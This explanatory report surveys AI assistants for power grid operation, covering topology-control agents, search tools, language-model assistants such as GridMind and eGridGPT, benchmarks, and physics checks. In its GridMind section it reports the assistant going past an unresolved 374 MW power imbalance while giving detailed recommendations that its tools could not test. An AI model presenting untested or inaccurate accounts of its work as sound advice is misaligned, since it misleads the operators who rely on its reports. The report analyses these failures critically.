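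Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested day-ahead planning on about 245 days with congestion, without random outages. They added a setting that ranges from redispatch only to switching only. Plans at the midpoint needed about a fifth of the redispatch used by redispatch alone and a little over half of the switching used by switching alone. They left 0.39 percent of the original overload, compared with 0.68 percent for redispatch alone and 5.2 percent for switching alone. On one difficult summer day, the midpoint plan called for switching at 8:00 and a moderate redispatch from about 9:30, when more switching would otherwise have been needed. The researchers expect smaller savings on real grids, partly because operators would skip switching actions that bring little benefit. Some of the actions also made overloads much worse when the wind forecast was wrong.

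### Simpler rewards and smaller grids

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, later examined which parts of the AlphaZero approach matter by testing variants in 28-day scenarios on the 14-substation grid. With enliteAI's reward, their agent survived 92.8 percent of the time steps, barely more than the 91.8 percent of a strong agent based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that reacts to the current state without looking ahead. The AlphaZero agent reached 98.4 percent with a reward based only on whether the grid had survived, but about 56 percent with a composite reward that combined several goals.

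Giving the agent more information did not help either. An agent that observed only line loadings learned faster and more steadily than one that also received voltages, generation and everything else the simulator offers, though their best scores were nearly the same. This result may not hold in real control rooms, where operators also have to watch voltage.

The AlphaZero agent got the better result but needed about 40 million training steps, against about 100,000 for the PPO agent. The scores are averages of the best point each training run reached, so they overstate both methods' performance. The 98.4 percent score on 14 substations doesn't show progress over enliteAI's 82.1 percent on 118, because the larger grid is a much harder problem and its lines disconnected at random. An agent based on PPO also won a 2023 rerun of the competition that enliteAI had won, so it is still unclear whether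 looking ahead works better than reacting.

### Copying a slower expert

Agents that learn by trial and error often settle on doing nothing, because the standard topology is usually good enough and better ones are rare (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*). Imitation learning avoids this by training a neural network on the choices of an expert, here a slow program that simulates every action.

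The same three researchers, two of them at TenneT, built such programs for the 14-substation grid. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova describe a greedy expert, which minimises the highest line loading now, and an N-1 expert, which looks among the actions that keep every line within its limit and minimises

ρ(N-1)(a) = max over l of ρ(a, l)

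where ρ(a, l) is the highest loading on any line after action a and the loss of line l. Despite its name, the N-1 expert checks only some of the lines, because the loss of certain others made the test grid almost impossible to operate.

The network learned from about 196,000 examples and matched the experts' choice in about 76 percent of new cases. It still completed 96.3 percent of simulated days when it acted alone, probably because several different actions often work. Rejecting its harmful suggestions after a quick simulation raised this to 99 percent. The best hybrid also handed control to the N-1 expert whenever a line exceeded its limit. It completed 99.97 percent of days, compared with the expert's 100 percent, and took 0.09 seconds per decision instead of 4.7. When lines failed without warning, the hybrid completed 95.2 percent of days and the expert 92.4 percent. The researchers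 suspect that the network does not choose rare, specialised actions and so tends to choose topologies that work under many conditions.

An ordinary neural network takes in the grid as one long list of numbers, with no built-in information about which elements are neighbours. A graph neural network represents each line end, generator and load as a point and passes information along the connections between them. These connections usually join the two ends of a line and the elements that share a busbar.

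This design has no direct connection between the two busbars of a substation, although the network needs information about what is on the other busbar to assess whether a line should move there. As a result, the network can't distinguish an element on the other busbar from one in a different substation. De Jong and colleagues call this the busbar information asymmetry and remove it by adding a separate type of connection between elements on different busbars of the same substation.

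The benefit was clearest for line outages that were absent from the training data. In those cases, the ordinary network matched the expert 35 percent of the time, the usual graph network 61 percent and the improved one 65 percent. Networks trained on those outages reached 81 percent. The gap was smaller when the networks had to run the grid, which they did successfully on 84, 86 and 88 percent of days, respectively. It almost disappeared when each could fall back on the N-1 expert. On this evidence, a buyer gains more from adding a good simulator to check the network's advice than from a better network, and should ask how an assistant performs when maintenance has changed the grid since its training. Speed and accuracy are also not enough for high-stakes use, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues, because operators must be able to audit the recommendations.

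### GridOptions: a varied set of plans without training

TenneT's GridOptions uses no trained model. It first calculates DC power flows for every permitted grouping at its nine substations, at each time of the day, with and without contingencies. To keep the number of groupings manageable, Viebahn and colleagues allow at most three open couplers and require at least two lines or other branches on each separated busbar. They also exclude any grouping in which a single loss would cut off part of the grid.

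The next step keeps topologies that stay within limits for long stretches of the day and makes sure that every time step has several to choose from. The software then builds plans, each of which specifies a topology for every time step. It treats the day as a map in which every topology at every time is a place, and every move to the next time step has a cost:

cost = w₁ · normal loading + w₂ · loading after a contingency + w₃ · switching times + w₄ · open couplers + w₅ · changes between topologies

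A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best plan for the day under a given set of weights. Nobody can determine the right weights in advance, so the software draws many sets at random. Some of the resulting plans keep loadings as low as possible, while others have higher loadings but need less switching.

Many of these plans are nearly identical, so the software groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, including the best on each objective. If a crew can't reach one substation, the operator is likely to find a plan that uses others. The remaining plans go on to the AC power flow calculation.

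Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans, with few switching times and few substations, often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. For a line at 115 percent of its limit, a 20 percent cut would remove the overload, but a 10 percent cut would not. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads at all but one time step. The calculations are more realistic than those in any competition because they used TenneT's operational grid model and forecasts. But the researchers do not say how many days they examined, and they report only calculated loadings, with no measurements taken after operators had switched. They also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but they give no figure for it and leave a fuller analysis to a later article.

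For the first deployment, TenneT simplified the method by giving operators a fixed shortlist of plans, tested against each new day's forecast. It did this because running a new search every evening took too long, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they could use it. The search ran separately on historical days, and the team updated the list perhaps once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators.

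### Does learning beat conventional optimisation?

GridOptions suggests that an assistant can be useful without learning anything. Some conventional methods can also prove that no better solution exists within their model. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (Abiala, Sang and Gerdes, 2026) tests a trained agent against one conventional method, mixed-integer linear programming. This method describes the grid in linear equations and gives each line a variable that is 1 if the line is in service and 0 if it is open. A solver then looks for the cheapest combination of open lines and generator outputs. The paper compares the two approaches' savings at 100 levels of demand on a test grid with 24 nodes and 38 lines.

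| Lines the method may open | Share of the solver's savings that the agent achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 77% |

The agent was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the solver, but it coordinated several switches poorly. Its average saving fell from about $8,500 per case when it could open up to three lines to about $7,900 when it could open up to four or five, even though it could still have opened only three. The solver gained little from opening more than three lines, so the agent's loss matters less than it appears to from the percentages.

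The speed figure also has caveats. The agent first learned from the solver's solutions, so a transmission system operator would still need the solver to produce training examples, and might need new ones after the grid changed. The comparison used the DC approximation, covered only line switching and did not require the grid to survive contingencies. The test grid was also small, and the argument for a faster method is strongest on large grids, where solvers struggle.

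Conventional search is also getting faster. Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization*, report a billion DC power flow calculations per second on graphics processors. At that rate, testing all 72,958 actions on the competition grid against the loss of each of its 186 lines would take about a hundredth of a second, and testing every pair of actions in the same way would take roughly eight minutes. enliteAI's agent beat a brute-force search that ran on a single processor core, looked at one action at a time and ignored later steps, so its win is weak evidence of what a modern search could do. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes a modern search that runs on graphics processors, keeps many different kinds of good solutions instead of only the best one, and passes the promising ones to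 an AC check.

Even in AlphaZero, much of the benefit comes from search. When Zetto and colleagues removed the learned guidance from their tree search, the agent still survived about 90 percent of time steps and reached that level with fewer training steps.

A mathematically optimal plan can be useless to an operator. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, ran a conventional optimiser on a 120-node model of the German grid in 2037. Over 12 hours, topology changes reduced its objective, a measure of cost with an extra penalty for curtailing renewable energy, by 47.3 percent. The plan required 76 switching actions, and from the sixth hour it alternated between two topologies almost every hour. The researchers did not expect operators to accept it. Keeping either topology for the rest of the period worsened the objective by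 at most 0.5 percent. The optimiser did not favour this steadier plan because its objective left out switching effort, equipment wear and staff availability. The same would be true of a trained agent with that objective. GridOptions counts switching against a plan from the start.

Transmission system operators use conventional methods far more than machine learning. NESO found that 13 operators had topology tools at least partly in operation. No method was dominant, and only a handful of operators were in the early stages of using machine learning. NESO cites a tool from a commercial vendor in North America that saved $100 million in congestion costs, and attributes the savings seen so far to basic tools. It says trained models give answers very fast and sometimes find novel strategies, but warns that they are fragile when the network changes and need clean historical data.

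For day-ahead planning, where an hour of computing is acceptable, a buyer therefore has little reason to prefer a trained agent to a good search. The case for a trained agent is stronger when operators of a large grid need an answer within seconds and the useful remedies involve several steps. The agent would propose candidates and a simulator would test them. To find out whether this works better than search, a buyer could test both methods with the same grid, permitted actions, contingencies and time limit, and take into account the retraining needed after each major change to the grid.

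## Producing advice with language models

The agents and search programs described so far take in the state of the grid and return switching actions. They can't identify which procedure applies to an alarm, or answer a question they weren't programmed to answer. A language model can attempt both. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, which lets it answer questions in plain language, summarise documents and write commands for other software.

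An operator may need to find one paragraph within minutes among several thousand pages of reliability standards, regional manuals and the utility's own procedures. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,926 pages in the North American reliability standards alone. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches such documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question, so the answer can link to its source. A language model can also condense a flood of alarms into a few sentences, or turn "what if we lose this line tonight?" into a request to a power flow program.

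In *Connecting Minds*, an assessment published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Chen and Anderson (2025) propose twenty uses for language models, five each in grid operations, asset management, planning and analytics, and energy management and protection. They concentrate on applications that utilities could realistically deploy, and give example inputs and outputs for each. Because these are proposals, they don't show how often the models' answers would be right.

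Fluent text is not evidence that the calculation behind it is correct. PNNL (2026) explains that language models learn to predict which words are likely to come next. A wrong voltage can fit a sentence as well as the right one. Trashchenkov (2026) points out in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that a restoration plan can read well and still cut power to the wrong line. A reader of the explanation may miss the error, because it appears only when someone recalculates the plan's effects on the grid.

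Most designs leave the arithmetic to conventional software. Developers give the language model a list of programs, called tools, with the inputs each one needs. The model writes a structured command, and ordinary code runs the program and returns the result as text for the model to use in its answer.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an operator facing the Logan–Sprigg problem asks, "If we lose Logan–Sprigg at this evening's peak, how low does the voltage at Holsto go, and what can I do?" The assistant has to complete five steps, and an error in any of them can carry through to its answer.

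1. Interpret the question. The assistant has to identify the line, the substation and the time. It could pick a substation with a similar name, or analyse the grid as it is now instead of at the evening peak.
2. Choose the grid model. A case saved this morning may still include a line that a crew has since taken out of service. The calculation will usually run without complaint.
3. Call the program. The question needs an AC power flow with this evening's planned generation. If the assistant runs a DC one instead, some programs fill in a healthy-looking voltage of 1.0 per unit everywhere. An optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator outputs that respect the limits, would rearrange the generators first and report the voltage on a grid that the operator does not have.
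4. Read the result. A voltage of 110 kilovolts is dangerously low at a 138-kilovolt substation but acceptable at a 115-kilovolt one. The assistant could also mistake amperes for kiloamperes, or a fraction for a percentage.
5. Write the answer. The assistant could omit the program's warning that one case had no solution. It could also give a deadline of 30 minutes where the manual gives 15, or cite a procedure that does not exist.

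In all of these cases, the power flow program can correctly calculate what the command specifies, while the operator receives either a clear answer to a question they didn't ask or a misleading account of the correct result.

### eGridGPT: suggestions filtered through a simulated grid

Choi and colleagues designed eGridGPT at the US laboratory now named NLR. A language model receives the operator's question, live measurements, and the results of state estimation and contingency analysis, then drafts suggestions. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that follows its current condition, tests these suggestions and passes the most promising to the operator.

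The operator then assesses these options and can add complications, such as a failure of communications equipment. The digital twin runs again, and a second filter removes any option that could cause a major disruption. The operator reviews the remaining options and decides. Choi and colleagues keep a person in this role because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

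The filters should remove many bad suggestions, but they can also remove good ones if the simulated grid is wrong. As with alarm sorting, the operator therefore needs access to the rejected suggestions and the reasons they were rejected.

The model is trained first on general power engineering, then on the standards and procedures that control rooms follow, and finally on the utility's own logs, settings and procedures. Choi and colleagues restrict the design to open models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, that a utility can run on its own computers without public network access. They plan to test the model on the certification exam that North American operators must pass, but report no score.

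Their only test covers a narrower task: matching equipment in the real-time grid model to the same equipment in the planning model, where it often has different names and numbers. Matching by hand takes staff several weeks. Mistral 7B, a small language model, produced matches within a minute. The researchers used these matches to adjust a planning model to real-time conditions, then simulated the same event on the adjusted model and on the real-time one. The flow on a major transmission path and the frequency at one location were very similar in the two simulations.

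The researchers treat this similarity as validation, but they do not report how many matches were right. Two curves can agree even if the model has mismatched some smaller equipment elsewhere. The test also does not show whether eGridGPT gives operators good advice. It does address a weakness in the larger design, because a digital twin cannot properly test a suggestion that the software has matched to the wrong equipment.

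The project's newer alarm tool, SEA-IT, also runs on local computers. In the June 2026 presentation that shows it, Choi still lists accuracy among the obstacles to using AI in grid operation, along with extreme cases that are missing from the training data.

### GridMind: language models that call grid software

GridMind, the Argonne prototype, divides the work among several agents. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and tools, rather than a program that learns by trial and error. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a planner that decides which agent should handle a request, a coordinator that passes information between agents, and two specialists, one that runs optimal power flow calculations and one that runs contingency analyses. Both specialists use pandapower, an open-source grid simulator.

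If a user asks the assistant to solve a test grid and then find its most critical equipment, the first specialist loads the grid and runs the optimisation. Ordinary code stores the result in a fixed format, with named fields for cost, generator outputs, line loadings and the lowest and highest voltages. A log records later changes, such as a higher load at one substation, so the second specialist can check whether the stored result is still valid. The second specialist then simulates the loss of each line and transformer, and the language model ranks and explains the results.

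GridMind's design includes checks on whether the calculation found a solution and whether power is in balance. According to Jin and colleagues, its instructions also forbid the model to make up results and require it to use tools for numbers, but the two sets of instructions printed in the paper's appendix do not include that rule.

Jin and colleagues tested GridMind on standard grids with 14 to 300 substations, using six language models. In the optimal power flow test, they measured whether the answers were correct and how long they took. All six models had a 100 percent success rate on the 118-substation grid. This shows the models could select the right tool and pass it the right case, but the request was unambiguous and the solver did the difficult part.

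The second test asked for the five most critical lines on the same grid and the highest overload that their loss would cause.

| Language model | Time | Lines named, by index | Highest overload reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.7 s | 6, 7, 0, 171, 49 | 137% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.8 s | 7, 0, 171, 49, 9 | 165% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 26.2 s | 6, 7, 0, 171, 49 | 137% |
| o4-mini | 34.2 s | 6, 7, 0, 171, 49 | 137% |
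| o3 | 24.6 s | 6, 7, 0, 171, 49 | 137% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3 s | 6, 7, 0, 171, 49 | 137% |

Jin and colleagues treat agreement among five models as a sign of accuracy and attribute GPT-5 Mini's different answer mainly to differences in architecture and training. Those differences are not a sufficient explanation if the same solver supplied every number. Four of GPT-5 Mini's five lines also appear in the other models' lists, where no overload exceeds 137 percent, so the 165 percent overload it reported should be on line 9. In that case, the other five models left out the worst overload. Otherwise, GPT-5 Mini's number was wrong or the models analysed different grid states. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to settle the matter, although simulating every loss would provide one once someone defined "critical".

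A session log in the appendix contains a third answer. In that answer, none of the 186 single losses on the 118-substation grid causes an overload. The five elements are the same as the majority's, but they are ranked by their effect on voltage, and element 0 is listed as a transformer instead of a line.

The log also shows generators supplying 3,868 MW against a load of 4,242 MW, a gap of about 374 MW. GridMind's stated tolerance is 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on the usual 100-megavolt-ampere base, yet the software rated the solution 7.2 out of 10 and continued. The paper lists 54 generators for this grid but the log shows only 53, so the generation total probably omits the generator that balances the system. The power flow may therefore have been correct and the summary given to the language model wrong.

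GridMind reported the gap and told the user to resolve it before relying on fine margins, but still gave detailed recommendations. It said the lines had ample spare capacity because the highest loading was only about 4 percent. On a grid carrying more than 4,000 MW, that figure looks more like the result of placeholder values for missing line ratings. GridMind also recommended new capacitors and different transformer settings, although none of the seven tools listed for the two specialists can simulate either change.

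### Tests on newer models

Newer models have since replaced all six models in the GridMind tests, so the results can't show how well a current model would do. Several other benchmarks now provide broader evidence.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, tested models on questions that specialists had written and reviewed (EPRI Journal). *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that GPT-5 came first on difficult open-ended questions, but that the overall results were poor.

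Trashchenkov's benchmark from June 2026 contains 41 kinds of task, including short-circuit calculations, generator schedules and contingency screening. A program grades the answers by recomputing the relevant quantities and ignores the written explanation. The score also depends on the software that runs the model, gives it the task and handles its files, so the table lists both the model and the software.

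| Language model | Software running it | Average score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.97 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.93 / 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.78 / 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.71 / 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenCode / Aider | 0.66 / 0.53 |

The first three also scored well on newly generated cases (0.97 to 1.00), so they had probably not just memorised the public answers. But the tasks involve small grids and do not require professional grid software, and each score comes from a single run. The weaker models made serious engineering errors. One reported a fault current a thousand times too small, and others broke battery limits or wrongly judged whether equipment met the rules for staying connected during a disturbance.

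These differences matter to utilities that cannot send grid data to an outside service. They may have to use an open model that fits on their own computers, and a high score from the best commercial model does little to help them choose one. A buyer should ask for results from the exact model and software that will run in the control room.

Running the benchmark also exposed an error in its checker. Three agents independently located a fault in the same section of a network, and the checker marked all of them wrong. Trashchenkov found that the agents were right. The benchmark's reference solver had not revealed the error because it used the same faulty code.

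Models did much worse when they had to decide what to calculate. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked them to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 possible double outages on a 39-substation grid. Each model could simulate only 80 of the outages. A simple rule of testing outages of the most heavily loaded lines first found 52 percent of the most severe ones. GPT-5.5 found 30 percent on average, though its results varied widely between versions of the grid. Qwen3.5 found 8 percent, about the same as choosing at random.

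The scoring separates finding a problem from reporting it with evidence. Command-R, another language model, simulated 13 percent of the worst cases but usually failed to submit a report, so it received credit for only 2 percent. None of the language models used the redispatch tool, even though the task allowed them to propose a remedy.

The limit of 80 simulations makes this test harder than the task would be in practice. Software can calculate 1,035 DC power flows almost instantly, and a well-designed assistant would call a program that checks them all. On a large grid with many possible combinations, though, a person or a program still has to choose which ones to examine. Mylonas and colleagues also used the DC approximation, so their results do not cover voltage problems.

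*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how well models find evidence. Its 300 questions require models to find and combine information from several linked sources with limited time and tool calls. The best model reached 74.2 percent joint accuracy. Together, these benchmarks suggest that strong models can now solve many small problems when the task supplies the data, but are less reliable when they have to find the data or plan the analysis themselves.

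### What trusted tools protect

In *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's feature story about the project, Kim says that all of the system's numerical results and recommendations come from trusted tools and that the system verifies them before the user sees them. Taking numbers from a solver removes one important source of error, because the language model no longer has to invent or estimate power-flow results. However, the model can still choose the wrong calculation or describe the result incorrectly.

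In GridMind's log, the recommendation to install a capacitor is a separate claim from the solver's calculation of the voltage after a line fails. The recommendation is tested only if someone adds the capacitor to the grid model and runs the calculation again. A number taken from the solver can also mislead if the answer attaches it to the wrong substation or leaves out the conditions under which it applies.

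Some developers add a check after the language model has written its answer. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to Argonne's despite the name, that assesses the effect of connecting new equipment to the grid. The system forces the language model to use tools for certain questions, then checks the written answer against the tool results. In its latest reported run, it passed 49 of 56 test scenarios. Comparing the numbers can catch a voltage that no tool produced, but may miss one calculated correctly from an outdated grid model.

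Showing the command helps with that problem. PNNL's *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026) describes a tool that turns questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries that people can inspect. Fixed software then charts the results, so the language model does not redraw or retype them. A control-room assistant could similarly show the grid model's timestamp, the equipment identifiers, the type of calculation and every warning beside its answer. The operator could then see if the assistant had used an outdated grid model or the wrong line.

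A language model's ability to turn a request into the right calculation also needs its own tests. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides 121 expert-written cases, each pairing a plain-language request with correct code for an optimal power flow. Some requests change the structure of the problem as well as its numbers. Such tests can reveal a missing limit that a solver cannot detect, because the solver enforces only the limits in the model it receives.

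PNNL is now exploring a different approach with Amazon Web Services (AWS), neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the pattern recognition of a trained model with explicit knowledge and reasoning, including the physics of the grid. In the Logan–Sprigg case, an explicit rule could reject any advice to disconnect customers unless the simulated voltage is below the load-dump limit. The language model could not override that rule, but the rule would still give the wrong result if the voltage came from the wrong substation.

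PNNL and its partners plan to test AWS's tools on emergencies such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid, using two control rooms at PNNL's operations centre that mirror real grid operations. PNNL announced the partnership in July 2026 without reporting any results. The work uses a hybrid cloud system, so even a successful trial would not show whether utilities that keep their grid data off the cloud could use the same tools.

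## Checking each recommendation against the physics of the grid

The grid responds to an action in the same way whether a trained agent, a search program, a language model or a colleague recommended it. A checking program therefore needs only the proposed action, a current model of the grid and a list of limits. The table orders the checks so that each one relies on those above it.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
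|---|---|---|
| Fresh and consistent data | An old snapshot, or meter readings that contradict each other | A wrong value that happens to agree with its neighbours |
| Available and permitted action | A switch nobody can reach in time, a plant under repair, an action the procedures forbid | All electrical consequences |
| AC power flow | A grid with no workable voltages | The effect of the next failure |
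| Thermal and voltage limits | Overloads and bad voltages straight after the action | The effect of the next failure |
| Contingency analysis of the resulting grid | Limits that the loss of one more element would break | Cascades, losses missing from the list, and what happens before the grid settles |
| Stability, where relevant | Voltage collapse, or generators falling out of step | Behaviour that the model of a generator or load leaves out |
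| Intermediate states of a switching sequence | A dangerous grid halfway through a safe plan | A breaker that sticks |
| The next hours' forecast | An action that works now and fails at the evening peak | Weather or demand outside the forecast range |

Checking starts with the data because every later check depends on them. Anderson and colleagues explain that contingency analysis needs a state estimate that has solved, or has come close enough for a power flow to start from it. A regional coordinator lacked such an estimate during the August 2003 blackout. When this happens, an assistant should display a warning instead of a recommendation.

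The permission check should come before the physics check because an action can pass a calculation even when the rules forbid it for good reason. For example, changing a transformer's tap, which sets the ratio between its two voltages, can raise a low voltage and so pass a simple voltage check. But it also typically worsens voltage stability and can cause voltage collapse. Most American utilities therefore forbid operators from changing taps to correct low voltage.

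American contingency software labels a possible loss "harmful" if it would push equipment above 100 percent of its rating or a voltage outside its limits, and "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to at least 95 percent of its normal rating. In practice, the list of losses covers only equipment above 99 kilovolts and generators of at least 50 MW, so a clean result does not rule out harm from losing smaller equipment.

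### Three lines and an action that looks free

An invented example shows why the contingency analysis has to use the grid as it would be after the action. Three identical lines, each limited to 500 MW, together carry 900 MW to a city. An assistant advises opening one to relieve equipment elsewhere. The other two then carry 450 MW each, or 90 percent of their limit, so the immediate check passes.

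If one of those two lines then fails, the last one carries 900 MW, or 180 percent of its limit. Protective relays would disconnect it, and the city would lose its whole supply. The operator could securely send 1,000 MW with three lines in service, because any two can carry that much, but only 500 MW with two. The action therefore requires 400 MW of redispatch or other relief, although the switching itself costs nothing.

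If each line had an emergency rating of 600 MW for 15 minutes, the operator could leave 600 MW flowing and would need only 300 MW of relief in advance. But the operator would also need a way to remove another 100 MW within 15 minutes of a failure.

An assistant can make this mistake by design. The monitoring program that triggers the agent in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* checks only the highest current line loading, though contingency analysis can be added. The search treats a state as critical when line loading exceeds 98 percent, so it would accept a loading of 90 percent. Buyers should ask which definition of "safe" each product uses before comparing success rates.

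The fuller check takes far more computing. If an assistant proposes 25 actions and the contingency list has 9,000 entries, checking every action against every contingency takes 225,000 power flow calculations. Finishing within five minutes would require 750 calculations per second. This is the main reason developers look for shortcuts, including the trained models described below.

### Stability, switching order and forecasts

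Contingency analysis compares the grid's settled state with limits that engineers set in advance, and cannot work out new limits as conditions change. When the grid runs close to a voltage stability limit, operators need a program that raises the load or the transfer step by step until the calculation has no solution, which shows how much margin is left. To check stability between generators, another program simulates the moments after a failure. The simulation can also show that an alarm from the contingency analysis was false.

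Static calculations can also miss the action of automatic protection schemes, some of which act when voltage or frequency stays below a threshold for a set time. A static calculation gives only the final voltage. If that voltage is back above the threshold, the calculation treats the scheme as idle, even though the earlier dip would have triggered it on the real grid. An assistant's checker should therefore request a stability study whenever an action affects a path with a stability cap or the connection of a large generator.

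A switching plan can pass through an unsafe state even when the final grid is safe. Suppose a fourth identical line is available in the example, and the plan is to put it into service and take one of the original three out. The final grid has three lines and is as secure as before. Closing the fourth line first briefly gives the grid four lines, but opening the old line first briefly leaves it with two, and one failure then would load the last line to 180 percent.

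A sequence of five switching steps puts the grid through four intermediate configurations, and each needs its own contingency analysis. The grid may stay in one of them for an hour while a crew drives to the next site, and if a breaker sticks, it is left there. The assistant should give the order of the steps as part of its advice and recheck the rest of the plan after each step.

The plan also has to work later in the day. If the transfer to the city rises from 900 to 1,050 MW by evening, two lines would carry 525 MW each and exceed their limits even if nothing fails. The checker can repeat its calculations for each coming hour at the low end, middle and high end of the forecast, but it can't check for a storm that the forecast leaves out.

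### Where DC power flow misleads

Leaving out resistance, the power on a line between two substations is

P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / x

The DC approximation sets both voltages to 1 per unit and replaces the sine of the angle difference with the angle difference in radians. At 30 degrees, replacing the sine overstates the flow by about 5 percent. If both voltages are 0.9 per unit, V₁V₂ is 0.81, so the line carries 19 percent less than it would at nominal voltage with the same angles.

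The larger danger is in what DC leaves out. The current that heats a line depends on reactive power and voltage as well as on megawatts. Take one of the two remaining lines in the example, which carries 450 MW, and suppose it also carries 200 megavars of reactive power at a voltage of 0.9 per unit. The current is then equivalent to

√(450² + 200²) / 0.9 ≈ 547

at nominal voltage. Against a limit of 500, the line is at 109 percent. The DC calculation shows 90 percent, and it gives no warning about the low voltage because it assumes there isn't one.

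DC power flow remains useful for shortening a list of candidate actions. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) puts its speed advantage over AC at five to ten times. But Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, warn that it can lead to highly suboptimal choices of which lines to switch. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, cites work that searched for demand patterns under which a plan from a DC optimisation has no valid AC solution. It is sensible to use DC to discard clearly bad actions, and to require an AC check before any action is recommended to the operator. The DC stage should keep near misses, since it can also make a good action look bad.

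### A failed calculation is a warning

An AC program usually starts from a guess of every voltage and angle, computes how far the resulting power flows are from the required ones, and repeatedly adjusts the guess until the mismatch is tiny. Sometimes the mismatch never becomes tiny, and a simple case shows why this can be serious.

Suppose a power station holds its voltage at 1 per unit and feeds a load P through a line with reactance x. If the load draws no reactive power and the line has no resistance, the AC equations give the voltage V at the load as

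V² = ½ + ½ √(1 − 4x²P²)

| xP | Voltage at the load |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Above 0.50 | No solution |

As the load grows, voltage falls slowly at first and then steeply. Beyond xP = 0.50, the number under the square root is negative and no voltage satisfies the equations, so the line can't deliver that much power to that load. Engineers call the plot of voltage against load the nose curve, and its tip is the maximum load. The DC version of the problem, θ = xP, has a solution for any load.

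A calculation can also fail for less alarming reasons, such as a poor starting guess or an error in the grid model. The program cannot distinguish these failures from one caused by a real voltage collapse, so an engineer has to investigate. The pilot participant in the experiment by Wenskovitch and colleagues had to deal with a contingency tool that failed to reach a solution.

If a power flow fails to solve, it produces no voltages or flows to check, so a program that counts broken limits will count none. A filter that accepts any action with zero violations could then approve the most dangerous action on the list. A checker therefore needs at least three results: passed, failed and unsolved. It should let a recommendation through only if the result is "passed". The Grid2Op simulator similarly treats a power flow that fails to converge as a blackout.

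### Surrogate models and grid foundation models

A surrogate model is a trained model that approximates a slower physical calculation. Developers solve many thousands of power flows with a conventional program, then train a neural network to reproduce the answers. The network is much faster because it computes each answer in one pass, without repeated correction.

Developers train a grid foundation model, which is a type of surrogate, on many grids in the hope that it will also work on grids outside the training data. In July 2026, POWER magazine reported a talk by Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose teams build such models. Hamann said operators analyse only a handful of the billions of plausible scenarios, and claimed speedups of up to a thousandfold. The same article describes a topology assistant that Siemens Energy and its partners plan to build as an open-source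 prototype and test against conventional power flow methods.

Speed is easier to establish than accuracy. *GENCO* (2026) reports a foundation-model design whose active-power errors were about 2.5 times smaller than those of DC power flow on a Hydro-Québec grid. A more specialised model from the utility's research institute did worse than DC power flow on the same measure. Both models were trained on synthetic cases from that grid, so the comparison shows how they perform on a familiar grid.

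In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three released models under unfamiliar conditions. They removed, added and lengthened lines, raised demand, and used grids that the models had not been trained on. GENCO calculates power flows, while LUMINA and GridSFM determine generator outputs. They compared each model with the corresponding DC method.

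Without further training on the 118-substation grid, GENCO was less accurate than DC in every case with changed lines. A version trained further on that grid was more accurate than DC in those cases, but its error grew by a factor of up to 5.5 after line removals and up to 20 after a line addition. Increasing the number of solved training examples beyond 10,000 continued to improve accuracy on the original grid but not on the changed ones.

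Additions are harder because developers usually create training examples by taking lines out of a grid, so every example is as strongly connected as the full grid or weaker. A new line makes the grid more strongly connected than any of them, and no blend of the examples resembles it. Jolotia and Pareek prove this for the DC equations and offer it as an indication for AC. They did not test splitting a substation into two electrical points, which topology assistants often suggest, so a buyer would have to test that separately.

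Users would also have had no warning of these failures. LUMINA's inputs do not include a line's reactance, resistance or rating, so its answer stayed the same however much the researchers lengthened the lines. On the 118-substation grid, it was five times as accurate as DC in choosing generator outputs when the lines were their normal length, but 1.8 times worse than DC when they were six times as long. Its power imbalance, the only error a user could see without a solver, was the same in both cases.

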